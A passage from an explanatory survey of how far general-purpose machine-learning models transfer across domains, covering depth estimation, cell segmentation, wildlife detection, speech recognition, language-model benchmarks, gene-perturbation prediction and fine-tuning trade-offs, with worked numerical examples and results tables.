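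MiDaS was still far from universal in the strict sense. On street scenes from the KITTI dataset, 23.9% of its distances were wrong by a factor of more than 1.25, even after correcting for scale and shift, compared with 5.5% for a specialist model trained on KITTI. On the NYU dataset of rooms, the same specialist was wrong on 33.3% of pixels and MiDaS on 9.6%. MiDaS was the better choice for an unknown scene, but a company that needed only street scenes would have had about four times as many errors with MiDaS as with the specialist.

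### From MiDaS to Depth Anything 3

Later models also ignored scale and shift but used much more data. *MiDaS v3.1* (2023) describes newer backbones and a training collection that had grown over several releases. *Depth Anything* (2024) added 62 million unlabelled photographs to 1.5 million labelled ones. A "teacher" network learned from the labelled images and estimated depth for the others, and a "student" network then learned from both sets. At first the extra photographs did not help, probably because the student and teacher tended to make the same mistakes. They helped once the researchers distorted the student's copies by changing colours, blurring, or pasting part of one picture into another. The teacher still worked from clean copies.

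*Depth Anything V2* (2024) trained its teacher model only on 595,000 computer-generated images, which have precise depth labels. *Depth Anything 3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used many more computer-generated datasets and extended the method to several views of the same scene. The table gives the percentage of pixels whose predicted depth is within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth, after correcting for scale and shift. The last column is for the version that works from one image.

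| Test images | MiDaS v3.1 | Depth Anything | Depth Anything V2 | Depth Anything 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Streets (KITTI) | 85.0 | 94.7 | 94.6 | 97.1 |
| Rooms (NYU) | 98.0 | 98.1 | 97.9 | 98.0 |
| Laser-scanned scenes (ETH3D) | 86.7 | 88.2 | 86.5 | 98.8 |
| Animated film (Sintel) | 69.9 | 76.0 | 77.2 | 82.3 |

MiDaS v3.1 was trained on images from KITTI and NYU. The first Depth Anything was trained without labelled images from either, yet it did better than MiDaS on KITTI and about as well on NYU. Depth Anything 3 is wrong on 2.9% of KITTI pixels, about half the error of the 2019 specialist. The tests may differ in detail, and specialists have improved since 2019, but this is the kind of result the strict definition requires. Sintel, the animated film, remains hard. The survey *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* (2026) reports scores between 64% and 74% on Sintel for four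 recent models, three of which scored above 98% on KITTI.

All these scores benefit from a scale and shift that the evaluator fits to the true depths of each test image, which a user would not have. A user with two measured distances could calculate the scale and shift from those. In the earlier example, knowing that the first and third points have inverse depths 1 and 3 gives s = (3 − 1)/(18 − 10) = 0.25, and then t = 1 − 0.25 × 10 = −1.5. Real predictions contain errors, so more than two measurements would be safer. The model's weights stay fixed, but each image needs its own small calibration.

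### When the user needs metres

Without that calibration, the predictions 10, 14 and 18 fit many scenes, including points at 1, 1/2 and 1/3 of a metre and points at 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a metre, whose inverse depths are 2, 3 and 4. The farthest point is three times as far away as the nearest in the first scene, but only twice as far in the second. So the predictions give the order of the points by distance, but not the proportions between those distances. The order may be enough to blur the background of a portrait. Having only the order is a serious limit for robot mapping, augmented reality and self-driving cars, according to *Survey on Monocular Metric Depth Estimation* (2025).

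Estimating absolute distance also depends on the camera. Doubling the focal length makes an object look twice as large, much as halving its distance would. Lin and colleagues therefore trained a separate model for absolute depth and converted every training label to a standard focal length of 300 pixels. For a camera with a focal length of 600 pixels, a person 10 metres away gets the label 5, so the user has to double the model's output to recover the true distance. A user who wrongly assumed 300 pixels would place the person at 5 metres.

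*Depth Pro 2* (Hu, Mihajlovic and colleagues, 2026) reports results on the same measure as before, both with scale and shift corrected for each image ("aligned") and without that correction ("absolute"). The Depth Anything 3 model here is a different version from the one in the previous table.

| Test images | Depth Anything 3, aligned | Depth Anything 3, absolute | Depth Pro 2, aligned | Depth Pro 2, absolute | Depth Pro 2, absolute, focal length estimated |
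|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI (streets) | 95.2 | 79.3 | 98.4 | 98.2 | 87.9 |
| ETH3D (indoors and outdoors) | 98.3 | 83.7 | 99.6 | 97.8 | 91.8 |
| Middlebury (indoors) | 99.0 | 73.9 | 99.9 | 73.9 | 79.1 |
| Booster (indoors) | 99.1 | 71.6 | 99.7 | 65.7 | 43.1 |
| Sintel (animated film) | 76.7 | 21.9 | 86.0 | 60.2 | 43.4 |
| Spring (computer-generated) | 83.5 | 17.2 | 89.8 | 20.5 | 37.0 |

On street scenes, Depth Pro 2 loses almost no accuracy when given the focal length, probably in large part because its training data include real driving scenes from another dataset and a synthetic version of KITTI. On Booster, a dataset of real indoor images, its absolute depth is wrong for a third of the pixels, although nearly all are right after alignment.

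Spring is a less fair test because the makers of an artificial scene choose its scale. The MapAnything model reached 96.7% on Spring, but Hu and colleagues don't count that result as zero-shot. A network can evidently learn the scale of one dataset, but this does not help with the next one.

A missing focal length adds another source of error. Hu and colleagues trained a small network to estimate it from the picture. The estimate was within 25% of the truth for 88.6% of images, averaged over six datasets, compared with 71.7% for the previous version. Because distance scales with focal length, an error above 25% can make every distance in the picture count as wrong by this measure. Two errors sometimes cancel, which may be why Depth Pro 2 did better on Middlebury and Spring with an estimated focal length than with the true one.

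### Outlining cells

Biologists outline cells in microscope images to count them, measure them and see how a drug changes their shape. Laboratories use different stains, microscopes and cell types, and tools trained on one kind of image often do worse on another. Cellpose, first released as a general-purpose tool in 2020, handles part of this variety through the type of output it predicts.

A network that only labels each pixel as "cell" or "background" will merge two cells that touch. Cellpose also predicts an arrow for each pixel, which points along a path towards the centre of its cell. Suppose a row of ten pixels covers two touching cells, with five pixels in each. All ten are labelled "cell", so the labels alone show one object. The arrows in the first five pixels point towards the third pixel, and those in the last five point towards the eighth. The software follows the arrows from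 every pixel and groups the pixels that end up in the same place, which gives two cells. The method works for round or elongated cells and doesn't require the user to specify the cell type.

The first version of Cellpose, which its documentation describes as "a generalist algorithm", did not end the need for local training. The second version, from 2022 and subtitled "how to train your own model", let users correct outlines on their own images and retrain the network. The third version added a way to restore poor images before segmentation.

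In 2025, Pachitariu, Rariden and Stringer returned to the goal of one general model with Cellpose-SAM, which combines the pretrained backbone of Segment Anything with Cellpose's arrows. During training they shuffled the colour channels, because laboratories differ in which colour shows which part of the cell. They also varied the size of the cells, added noise and blur, and lowered the resolution. The tutorial *Image Segmentation with CellPose-SAM* reports that version 4.0.3 of the software came with a single model, and shows the program's warning that the larger network runs slowly without a graphics processor.

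Cellpose-SAM's developers report that it agrees with human outlines substantially better than people agree with each other, which they call "superhuman generalization", and that it comes close to the limit that a consensus of many people would reach. They estimate that such a consensus would have about half the error rate of a single annotator. For example, if two annotators each make mistakes on 10% of cells, and rarely on the same ones, they will disagree on about 20%, while a perfect consensus would disagree with each of them on only 10%.

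This is an impressive standard, but the developers ran the comparison themselves. "Superhuman" also has a narrow meaning here, since a model can outperform a second annotator by averaging out individual annotators' habits, without any information about cells that the annotators lack.

A laboratory that gets poor results may need very little data to improve them. *CellSeg1* (2024) adapted Segment Anything by training a small set of extra weights on one image. Its average precision across 19 cell datasets was 0.81, counting a cell as found if the predicted and true outlines overlapped by at least half. This was comparable to existing models trained on more than 500 images. Training worked best on an image with a few dozen carefully outlined, densely packed cells of varied sizes. These results are evidence that a backbone can be reused, but not that one set of weights works for every dataset.

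### Finding animals and naming them

MegaDetector, a widely used tool for wildlife cameras, draws boxes around animals, people and vehicles but doesn't identify species. A project can use it to discard empty pictures and pass the rest to a person or a local classifier. This split fits the camera-location experiment by Beery and colleagues, in which new locations doubled the error rate for identifying species but hardly affected a detector.

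Google's SpeciesNet is meant to make the local classifier unnecessary. The Wildlife Insights platform has used it since 2019, and Google released it to the public in March 2025, as PetaPixel's *Google Releases AI Model to Identify Wildlife Species in Trail Camera Images* (2025) reported. It combines MegaDetector with a classifier, according to EcoViz-AI's model description. Google's *How our open-source AI model SpeciesNet is helping to promote wildlife conservation* reports that it covers nearly 2,500 categories of mammals, birds and reptiles.

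SpeciesNet was trained on more than 65 million images from conservation projects, according to WWF's *using the power of ai to identify and track species*. WWF reports that the model detects 99.4% of images that contain animals, and that 98.7% of its animal detections are correct. When it names a species, it is right 94.5% of the time.

These figures don't show that the model works equally well everywhere. The 94.5% covers only the images for which the model named a species. If it named one for half the animal images, it would be right for about 47% of all animal images. The figure also combines results from many places, so it would be the same if accuracy were 97% in regions that supplied nine-tenths of the test images and 72% in the others. An ecologist working in one of those other regions would need results from that region.

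The share of the detector's detections that are correct, 98.7%, also depends on how many images are empty, which is the prevalence effect described in the first section. If half of the test images contained animals, the reported figures imply a false alarm on about 1.3% of empty images. At a site where moving grass triggers the camera and only 5% of images contain an animal, the same error rates would make only about 80% of detections correct.

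### Do the failures fit the explanation?

In the successful parts of these tasks, the answer means the same thing in every domain. "Nearer" means the same in a kitchen as in a street, and "animal" means the same in any country, whereas "block" in one of the Roboflow datasets means a volleyball move. The training data also came from many sources, and the output leaves out local conventions such as the unit of distance, the colour of a stain or the list of species in a park.

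Reusable backbones helped too. Ranftl and colleagues found that a backbone's accuracy on ImageNet strongly predicted how well it performed at depth estimation, and better backbones improved results by up to 15%. Depth Pro 2 starts from the DINOv3 backbone, and Cellpose added models based on it in June 2026.

Absolute depth is a useful counterexample, because successes alone cannot show which of these features matter. A metre means the same everywhere, and Depth Pro 2 learned from 19 varied datasets, yet its absolute distances are poor on Booster. The model lacks information, since a picture may not determine the scale without an object of known size or a measured distance.

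The first Cellpose-SAM had a different weakness, which was that it sometimes outlined nonexistent cells in low-contrast regions. According to Cellpose's notes on the June 2026 update, a new version makes fewer such errors. The developers reduced them by releasing new weights for everyone, which suggests that the errors came more from a gap in training than from a limit of the task. But in a faint enough image, experts may also disagree about whether there is a cell, and then they have no shared standard for a correct answer.

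Species names mean the same thing everywhere, and SpeciesNet's training data come from many projects. *Automated wildlife identification from ALA camera-trap images using SpeciesNet* (Sharma and Zhao, 2026) applies the model to wild cats and feral pigs in Queensland, which are the same species there as on other continents. But SpeciesNet can't name every species, because it has 2,500 categories and there are more than 10,000 species of birds alone.

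The camera's location also helps distinguish similar-looking species. A large spotted cat is far more likely to be a leopard in Kenya and a jaguar in Peru. According to Karmactive's *Google SpeciesNet AI Hits 99.4% Animal Detection*, SpeciesNet takes geographic location as an additional input. It can give different answers in the two countries without retraining, as long as the user enters the right location.

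## Do universal models exist outside vision?

Researchers in speech, language, science and robotics also train large networks on broad data in the hope of using them everywhere. Results vary widely. A single set of weights came close to professional transcribers on English speech in 2022. But seven deep-learning models were worse at predicting how a cell responds when two of its genes are altered than a method that just adds together the effects of altering each gene alone.

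### Transcribing English

Speech researchers count mistakes with the word error rate (WER):

WER = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) / words in the correct transcript

On LibriSpeech, a standard set of audiobook recordings, a 2015 system had a word error rate of 5.3%, lower than the 5.8% its developers measured for people. By 2021 the best system had reached 1.4%. Yet on other recordings, models trained on LibriSpeech made roughly twice as many errors as a person. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) suspect that the comparison with people was misleading because the models, unlike the people, had been trained on recordings from the same collection (*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*).

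Their own system, OpenAI's Whisper, had no such training. The team trained it on 680,000 hours of online audio with transcripts, after filtering out transcripts that seemed to come from other speech-recognition software.

1. Software cuts the audio into 30-second segments and measures the strength of 80 frequency bands every 10 milliseconds.
2. An encoder network turns these measurements into features.
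3. A decoder network produces the transcript piece by piece, using the features and the text so far. Markers at the start specify the language and whether to transcribe the speech or translate it into English, so the same weights do both.

Radford and colleagues compared Whisper with a version of wav2vec 2.0, an earlier speech model, that was trained on LibriSpeech and matched Whisper's WER on it. The table gives WER in percent for some of the test sets.

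| Recordings | wav2vec 2.0 | Whisper |
|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks (LibriSpeech, clean) | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Sentences read by volunteers (Common Voice) | 29.9 | 9.0 |
| Interviews in African American English (CORAAL) | 35.6 | 16.2 |
| Telephone calls (CallHome) | 34.8 | 17.6 |
| Dinner parties (CHiME-6) | 65.8 | 25.5 |
| Meetings, headset microphones (AMI) | 37.0 | 16.9 |
| Meetings, one distant microphone (AMI) | 67.6 | 36.4 |

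Whisper made 55.2% fewer errors on average over the 13 test sets other than clean LibriSpeech. On 25 recordings of broadcasts, calls and meetings, human transcribers working without software had a WER a fraction of a percentage point lower than Whisper's. This is good evidence for the strongest grade of universality, though the sample is small.

Whisper was not the best model on every kind of recording. The 1.4% system made about half as many errors on LibriSpeech. Several specialist models also beat Whisper on LibriSpeech recordings with little added noise, but Whisper beat all of them once the researchers mixed in loud pub chatter. In the two rows for meetings, the weights and the kind of meeting were the same, but a distant microphone more than doubled the error rate.

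Transcription has local conventions too, such as how to write numbers and contractions. Whisper was given no examples of any test collection's style, so Radford and colleagues standardised all the transcripts before counting errors. On several collections this cut the WER by up to half. They warn that their rules may suit Whisper's style better than other models'. A user who needs a house style would have to add a step to produce it.

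Early versions of Whisper also tended to include speakers' names, which were almost always wrong. Online transcripts often name the speaker, but 30 seconds of audio is rarely enough to identify who is talking. The team fixed the problem by briefly fine-tuning the models on transcripts without names. Similarly, depth-estimation models became more general by leaving out scale, which cannot be determined from a picture.

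### Languages with few recordings

Only 117,000 of Whisper's training hours cover the 96 languages other than English. Radford and colleagues found that the amount of training data in a language strongly predicted Whisper's accuracy in it (R² = 0.83 on logarithmic scales). The WER halved for every sixteenfold increase in data, so

WER ∝ hours^(−1/4)

By this rule, a language with 100 hours of training data and a WER of 40% would need 25,600 hours to reach 10%. Some languages did worse than the rule predicts, including Hebrew, Telugu, Chinese and Korean, which have their own scripts and are only distantly related to most of the training languages.

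More data of the same kind had nearly stopped helping in English. When the researchers increased the whole training set from about 54,000 to 681,000 hours, the average WER fell from 10.9% to 9.9% on English tests and from 36.4% to 29.2% on multilingual ones. The survey *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025) attributes Whisper's robustness to the scale and diversity of its data. The results by language fit this explanation, since the network and training method were the same for every language.

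Models fine-tuned on local labels could still beat Whisper if there were enough labels. On a multilingual collection of audiobooks with 10 hours of training data per language, Whisper had a word error rate of 7.3% without using any of that data, and the best fine-tuned model in the comparison had 9.7%. On VoxPopuli, a collection of parliamentary speeches with roughly ten times as much training data per language, Whisper had 13.6% and the best fine-tuned model had 8.1%. Some of the fine-tuned models may also have benefited from unlabelled VoxPopuli recordings in their pretraining.

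These results date from 2022, and newer systems may have narrowed the gaps. None of the test sets in the English comparison is dedicated to children's speech or to conversations between doctors and patients, so the average is weak evidence of how well Whisper would work in a school or a clinic.

### General language models in medicine and law

Large language models learn from text on almost every subject, including medicine and law. Many developers have trained a general model further on texts from one profession. *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024) compared medical models with the general models they came from to test whether this helps. Meditron-70B, for example, is Meta's Llama-2-70B with further training on clinical guidelines and medical articles. Each medical model starts from its general model's weights, so a difference in their scores mostly reflects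 the extra training.

None of the medical models that accept images consistently beat its general counterpart, and almost none of the text-only ones did. Medical models had looked better in earlier comparisons partly because of how researchers wrote the prompts. A language model's score can change with the wording of a question and the choice of worked examples before it. If a team tests both models with the wording that suits its medical model, the general model will score below its best. In the study, researchers instead chose prompts for each model separately and checked whether the remaining differences were statistically significant.

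This is strong evidence that this kind of extra training added little to those models, perhaps because they had already learned from similar texts. It is weaker evidence that a general model is near the best available level, since a different method of specialisation might have worked better. Llama 2 and Llama 3 are also several generations behind the systems that hospitals could buy in late 2026.

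A more recent comparison comes from law. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI tested its general model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on Harvey LAB-AA, a benchmark of legal assignments. Each assignment includes a detailed brief and several documents, and the model must find the relevant facts and produce work that meets every requirement. An invented citation means a score of zero on the main measure. OpenAI claims that Astra passed more than twice as often as Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's general model, and that Astra for Law, a version configured for lawyers, did better still.

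Even a leading general model did better with some adjustment to the profession, according to its maker's figures. "Configured" could mean different instructions and tools around the same weights, or it could mean further training. If the weights are the same, the result is consistent with the strongest grade for the network, but not for the whole product.

The format of the benchmark also helps a general model. The right answer to a legal question depends on the country and the date, but a brief can state both, which gives the model the kind of context that was missing from the chest X-rays. A lawyer who asks the same question without the brief may get an answer that is right for a different country.

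### Games with unknown rules

As with CLIP, broad training data make it hard to tell whether a language model can handle an unfamiliar task or has learned from similar ones. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the non-profit ARC Prize, consists of small turn-based games created for the benchmark. The player gets no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal by trying moves. Untrained people solved all 135 games, but the best model scored 0.37% at the launch in March 2026, as The Decoder reported. ARC Prize later revised the best launch score to 0.50%.

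By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software that connects a model to the game, and this score used a standard one in which the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. A second harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long histories. With it, Astra scored 99.9% and, in one run, needed fewer moves than the typical person on 96% of levels.

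Both scores come from the same model on the same date, so the difference isn't due to progress over time. With little reasoning and the standard harness, Astra scored only 17.5%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when it could keep its reasoning and compress its history. The same weights can therefore perform very differently depending on what information they receive at each step.

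ARC Prize's results table from 22 November 2026 lists GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. These figures are not comparable with 62.7%, because the table gives GPT-6 a score of 99.95%, which matches the second harness. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier benchmark of static puzzles, but only 2.6% on the games, which also require exploration.

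The best results are hard to explain if these models can only repeat their training data. Developers may have trained the models on similar games, which would make the test less novel than it was in March, but they still had to work out each private game's rules.

But a game is a much easier setting than most of those where people use models, because its rules never change, every action has a definite result, and the player can learn what is missing by making a move. A sepsis model can't give a patient a drug to see what happens, and it can't recover an unrecorded temperature by reasoning. ARC Prize itself cautions that the benchmark does not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

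### Genomes, satellite images and forecasts

In the sciences, many developers have pretrained large networks on one type of data, such as DNA sequences, and offered them as foundation models for every task in the field. *Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines* (Xu, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) tested whether these models outperform a small one trained from scratch on the task's own data.

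For genomics and satellite images, they wrote a program called DASHA that automates what a specialist would do by hand.

1. It starts with ordinary convolutional networks, which combine neighbouring parts of the input in each layer.
2. For each layer, it searches for the best number of neighbours to combine and the best spacing between them.
3. It tries different training settings on the resulting networks.
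4. It trains the network that does best on validation data.

For forecasting, they used linear autoregression, a method about a century old that predicts the next value in a series from the previous K values:

x̂(t) = c + a₁x(t−1) + a₂x(t−2) + … + a_K x(t−K)

Earlier researchers had dismissed a related method after testing it with K no larger than about five. With hourly data, five values are too few to reveal a daily cycle. Xu and colleagues allowed K to be as large as 512, about three weeks of hourly data, and used statistical tests to choose K and to decide whether to predict the values or the changes between them.

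| Field | Best foundation model | Small local model | Foundation models that did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genomics, 18 tasks (average score, higher is better) | 0.725 | 0.761 | 0 of 10 |
| Satellite images, 9 tasks (average score, higher is better) | 78.8 | 77.9 | 3 of 11 |
| Forecasting, 28 tasks (average error, lower is better) | 0.538 | 0.551 | 4 of 9 |

The best forecasting model's error was only about 2% lower than the linear model's, although it had 5 million parameters and the linear model had at most 513. In genomics, much of the local models' lead came from one group of tasks about chemical changes to the proteins that package DNA. The satellite result may be out of date, since the later DINOv3 backbone beat the best earlier models on average in most of its satellite tests.

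Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison with a fifth of the training data. Only one foundation model outperformed the local models in satellite imaging, one in forecasting, and two in genomics. Defenders of foundation models often argue that pretraining matters most when labels are scarce, and a fifth of a large dataset can still be a lot of labels, so a laboratory with 50 examples might well get a different result.

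The genomics scores also suggest that variety in training data matters more than volume. Two versions of the Nucleotide Transformer model each had 2.5 billion parameters. The one trained on 20.5 trillion letters of human DNA scored 0.656, while the one trained on 174 billion letters from many species scored 0.697. The human data was highly repetitive because any two people's genomes are almost identical.

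These experiments support only a universal training procedure, not a universal model. Even the shape of the network depended on the task. When Xu and colleagues ran the search 15 times on each of three genomics datasets, it found similar networks for the same dataset and different ones for different datasets. Both kinds of model were trained on data from the task they were tested on, so we can't tell from the study which would lose less accuracy in a new laboratory or region.

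### Predicting the effect of altering a gene

Biologists can raise or lower the activity of one gene in a cell and measure how the activity, or expression, of the others changes. With 20,000 genes, there are about 200 million possible pairs of genes, too many to test, so a model that predicted the results would be valuable. Several foundation models have learned from measurements of millions of single cells, and some developers claim their models can predict these results.

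In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested five of these foundation models and two other deep-learning models. They used data from other researchers, who had made 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes more active in one line of human cells. They trained the models on the data for all the single genes and half the pairs, then had them predict the expression of 1,000 genes for the other pairs. They repeated the test with five random splits of the pairs.

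They compared the models with a simple rule that adds up the effects of the two genes:

ŷ(A and B) = y(A) + y(B) − y(untreated)

If a gene's expression (on a logarithmic scale) is 2 in untreated cells, 3 after changing gene A and 2.5 after changing gene B, the rule predicts 3.5 after changing both. All seven models had substantially larger errors than the rule. The rule cannot find interactions, where the combined effect of two changes differs from the sum of their separate effects, but no model was better at finding them than a prediction that the cell would not change.

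When predicting the effect of altering a single gene that was missing from the training data, the models could not consistently beat the average of all the training results. A linear model consistently beat everything else after learning about the altered genes from the same kind of experiment in a different cell line. Its predictions were more accurate for genes that behaved similarly in both lines. So knowledge transferred between domains, but it came from experiments that altered genes. Pretraining on large collections of unaltered cells gave only a small benefit, which makes sense if those collections contain little information about the effect of an intervention.

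*Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025) similarly reports that a simple baseline outperforms the best deep-learning models. In *Systema*, simple averages did about as well as three established models on ten datasets.

A common objection is that the usual measures favour cautious predictions. Suppose altering a gene changes the expression of ten other genes by 1 each and leaves 990 unchanged. A prediction of no change has an error of √10, or about 3.2. A model that identifies the right ten genes but predicts a change of 2.5 for each has an error of about 4.7, although it would be far more useful to a biologist. *Diversity by Design* (2025) argues that such measures can give good scores to uninformative averages, and proposes others that give more weight to the genes that respond. The objection is fair, but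 it doesn't fully account for the models' poor results in the study by Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues, who got the same overall result with a measure based on correlation and with only the genes that changed most.

Newer models have made some progress. *PerturbDiff* (2026) beat the methods it was compared with on nearly all measures for two very large datasets, and came second on a smaller one. The paper also reports that simple methods that do well on one dataset often fail on others. *VCBench* (2026) tested nine models on new cell lines, donors and alterations, and found that simple baselines were still competitive.

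Results from November 2026 are also mixed. In *OCCAM* (2026), a new model came first in 8 of 12 comparisons with other trained models, but in only 5 of 12 when simple baselines were included. It was best at telling different alterations apart. On the H1 cell line, where the measurement method had also changed, all five deep-learning models predicted expression levels with 10 to 15 times the error of a baseline that used the average untreated cell. A biologist could therefore use such a model to decide which experiments to try first, but not to predict their exact results.

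*The Delta Gap* (2026) suggests that the difficulty lies in choosing which known alterations to compare with a new one. The researchers predicted the response to a new alteration by averaging the measured responses to similar known ones. The correlation with the true response was 0.21 when a model called GEARS chose the similar alterations, and 0.59 when the researchers chose them knowing the true response. The existing data thus contain useful comparisons that GEARS fails to find. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review, concludes that it is still unclear whether foundation models are better at this task.

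### Forces between atoms

Chemists and physicists call one type of model a universal interatomic potential. It takes the element and position of every atom in a material and predicts the total energy and the force on each atom. Software can then move the atoms a tiny distance, calculate the new forces and repeat. This simulates melting or a chemical reaction much faster than solving the equations of quantum mechanics at every step.

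Predicting the energy of an arrangement of atoms suits a universal model unusually well. The same arrangement has the same energy in every laboratory, and the atoms' elements and positions almost entirely determine it. One set of weights can therefore cover a large part of the periodic table.

The success is only partial, because the training data tend to include more crystals near their resting state than surfaces, defects and breaking bonds. The labels are also calculated, and different approximations can give different energies for the same atoms. A chemist who needs high accuracy for one material may therefore still fine-tune the model on calculations of that material.

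### Robots in unfamiliar places

A robot policy is a model that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. General policies are difficult to test, because a laboratory that always uses the same table and objects learns little about how they would work elsewhere. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and Lee, 2025) spread the testing across seven academic institutions, where evaluators compared policies in pairs without a fixed list of tasks or locations. They ran more than 600 of these paired tests on seven general policies, which ranked the policies more accurately than conventional tests at a single site.

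However, a buyer cannot tell from a ranking whether any of the policies is good enough, because a policy that succeeds 20% of the time still ranks above one that succeeds 10% of the time. All seven institutions also used the same robot platform, DROID, so the tests varied the surroundings and the task much more than the robot's body.

The highest recent success rate comes from industry. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. But a production line is more regular than a home, and the figure doesn't show how much training on local data the robot needed. Small failure rates also add up in longer tasks. If each of ten steps independently succeeds 96% of the time, the whole task succeeds only 66% of the time.

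### Data, answers and context

As in vision, the fields where one model works widely tend to have varied training data, a right answer that stays the same from place to place, and inputs that contain the information needed to find it.

| Task | Variety of training data | Same right answer everywhere? | Does the input contain what is needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribing English | Very high | Mostly, apart from writing style | Usually, if the recording is clear |
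| Transcribing rarer languages | Low | Mostly, apart from writing style | Usually, if the recording is clear |
| Legal work | High | No, law varies by country and date | Yes, if the user supplies it |
| ARC-AGI-3 games | Unclear, since the games are new | Yes, within one game | The player can find it by acting |
| Forecasting | Moderate | No, each series has its own pattern | Partly, in the series' own history |
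| Effects of altering genes | Few types of cell | No, it depends on the cell | Partly |
| Forces between atoms | High for crystals, lower elsewhere | Yes, for one method of calculation | Almost entirely |
| Robot movements | Low compared with text or images | No, it depends on the robot and the room | Partly, through cameras and other sensors |

The table's entries are rough judgements, and fields differ in too many other ways for it to prove much. Comparisons within a field are more informative, such as Whisper's results across languages or GPT-6 Astra's results with its two harnesses. In forecasting, even a linear model trained only on the history of the series it had to predict was competitive with most zero-shot foundation models over short periods. This is because that history is the most relevant context available.

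No experiment described here isolates the effect of having a right answer that stays the same across domains. A legal benchmark could do this by giving a model the same facts under the laws of two countries, first with the country named in the brief and then with the name removed.

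## How are models adapted, and what does it cost?

A site where a model works badly can often fix it without training a new one. The methods differ in what the site must supply and how much of the model they change.

| Method | What the site supplies | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| New threshold or recalibrated scores | Some labelled cases | One or two numbers |
| Linear layer on frozen features | Labelled cases of every class | The last layer |
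| Low-rank fine-tuning | Labelled cases of every class | A small add-on to the weights |
| Full fine-tuning | Preferably many labelled cases | All the weights |
| Pseudo-labels, feature alignment, test-time adaptation | Unlabelled inputs | Anything from under 1% of the weights to all of them |
| Prompting, examples, retrieval | A description or a few solved cases | Only the input |

### Repairs that need some labels

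The smallest repair leaves the network alone and corrects its scores. Logistic recalibration, a common method, uses labelled local cases to fit two numbers, a and b:

log-odds of the new score = a + b × log-odds of the old score

The prevalence correction in the first section, which divided the odds by eleven, sets b to 1 and a to −ln 11, or about −2.4. A value of b between 0 and 1 makes overconfident scores less extreme. Recalibration doesn't change how the model ranks patients.

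To improve the ranking, a site can train a new linear layer on the frozen backbone's features, a method called linear probing. This takes little compute, but the new layer can only use information already in the features. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença, 2026) describes a further limit for object detectors. Many detectors first propose regions that may hold an object and then classify each region, so a new final layer can't detect an object if the network never proposes its region.

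Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) also changes how the network computes its features but trains few weights. It freezes a layer's weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the layer uses W + BA. For a W with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, a B with 8 columns and an A with 8 rows, training adjusts 16,000 weights instead of a million. *Multi-Domain Biometric Recognition using Body Embeddings* (2025) describes LoRA as standard practice for efficient fine-tuning that preserves the pretrained features. A vendor can store one copy of W and a small add-on for each customer, and removing the add-on restores the original model.

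Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. It usually gives the highest accuracy in the domain the labels came from, but it can make the model worse in other domains.

### How fine-tuning distorts features

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared full fine-tuning with linear probing on ten distribution shifts, including sketches and satellite images from new regions. On new data from the domain that supplied the labels, fine-tuned models averaged 85% accuracy and linear probes 83%. On the shifted data, fine-tuned models averaged 59% and linear probes 66%.

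Suppose, for example, that the right answer is x₁ + x₂ and the backbone already computes this sum as a feature. The final layer multiplies the feature by a number v, which starts at 0. In the site's labelled data, x₂ is always 0.

1. Linear probing changes only v. It settles on v = 1, and the model is right everywhere.
2. Full fine-tuning changes v and the backbone's weights together. It stops as soon as v times the weight on x₁ equals 1, which in this case happens at v = 0.79 and a weight of 1.27.
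3. The site's data give no reason to change the weight on x₂, so it stays at 1.
4. The model now predicts x₁ + 0.79x₂. It is perfect on the site's own data and wrong wherever x₂ is not zero.

Stopping fine-tuning early doesn't solve the problem. Kumar and colleagues prove this for simple linear networks. In their experiments, when the pretrained features were good and the shift was large, fine-tuning didn't match the linear probe at any point in training.

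Their remedy is to train only the final layer first, then fine-tune the whole model. In the example, v is already 1 when fine-tuning starts, so there is no error left to correct and the backbone doesn't change. Across the ten shifts, this two-step method was 1 point more accurate than ordinary fine-tuning on familiar data and 10 points more accurate on shifted data. The first step adds little training time.

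Fine-tuning did better than linear probing under shift when the pretrained features were poorer or when the two domains were very similar. A site with unusual images and a weak backbone may therefore risk little by fine-tuning. But fine-tuning can do damage even when the pretrained features are good. Diaz and colleagues fine-tuned a medical backbone whose features change little between scanner types. On every dataset, the fine-tuned model did worse on new domains than their method with the backbone frozen.

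Specialisation can also remove much of a model's general ability. Chettaoui, Damer and Boutros (2025), in *Trade-offs in Cross-Domain Generalization of Foundation Model Fine-Tuned for Biometric Applications*, tested CLIP after fine-tuning for face recognition and for two kinds of fraud detection. The face recognition version improved by up to 58.5% on a large face benchmark, but its accuracy on the rebuilt ImageNet test set fell from 69.8% to 51.6%. The fraud detectors, which only have to separate two classes, lost less general ability, and larger versions of CLIP kept more of it than smaller ones.

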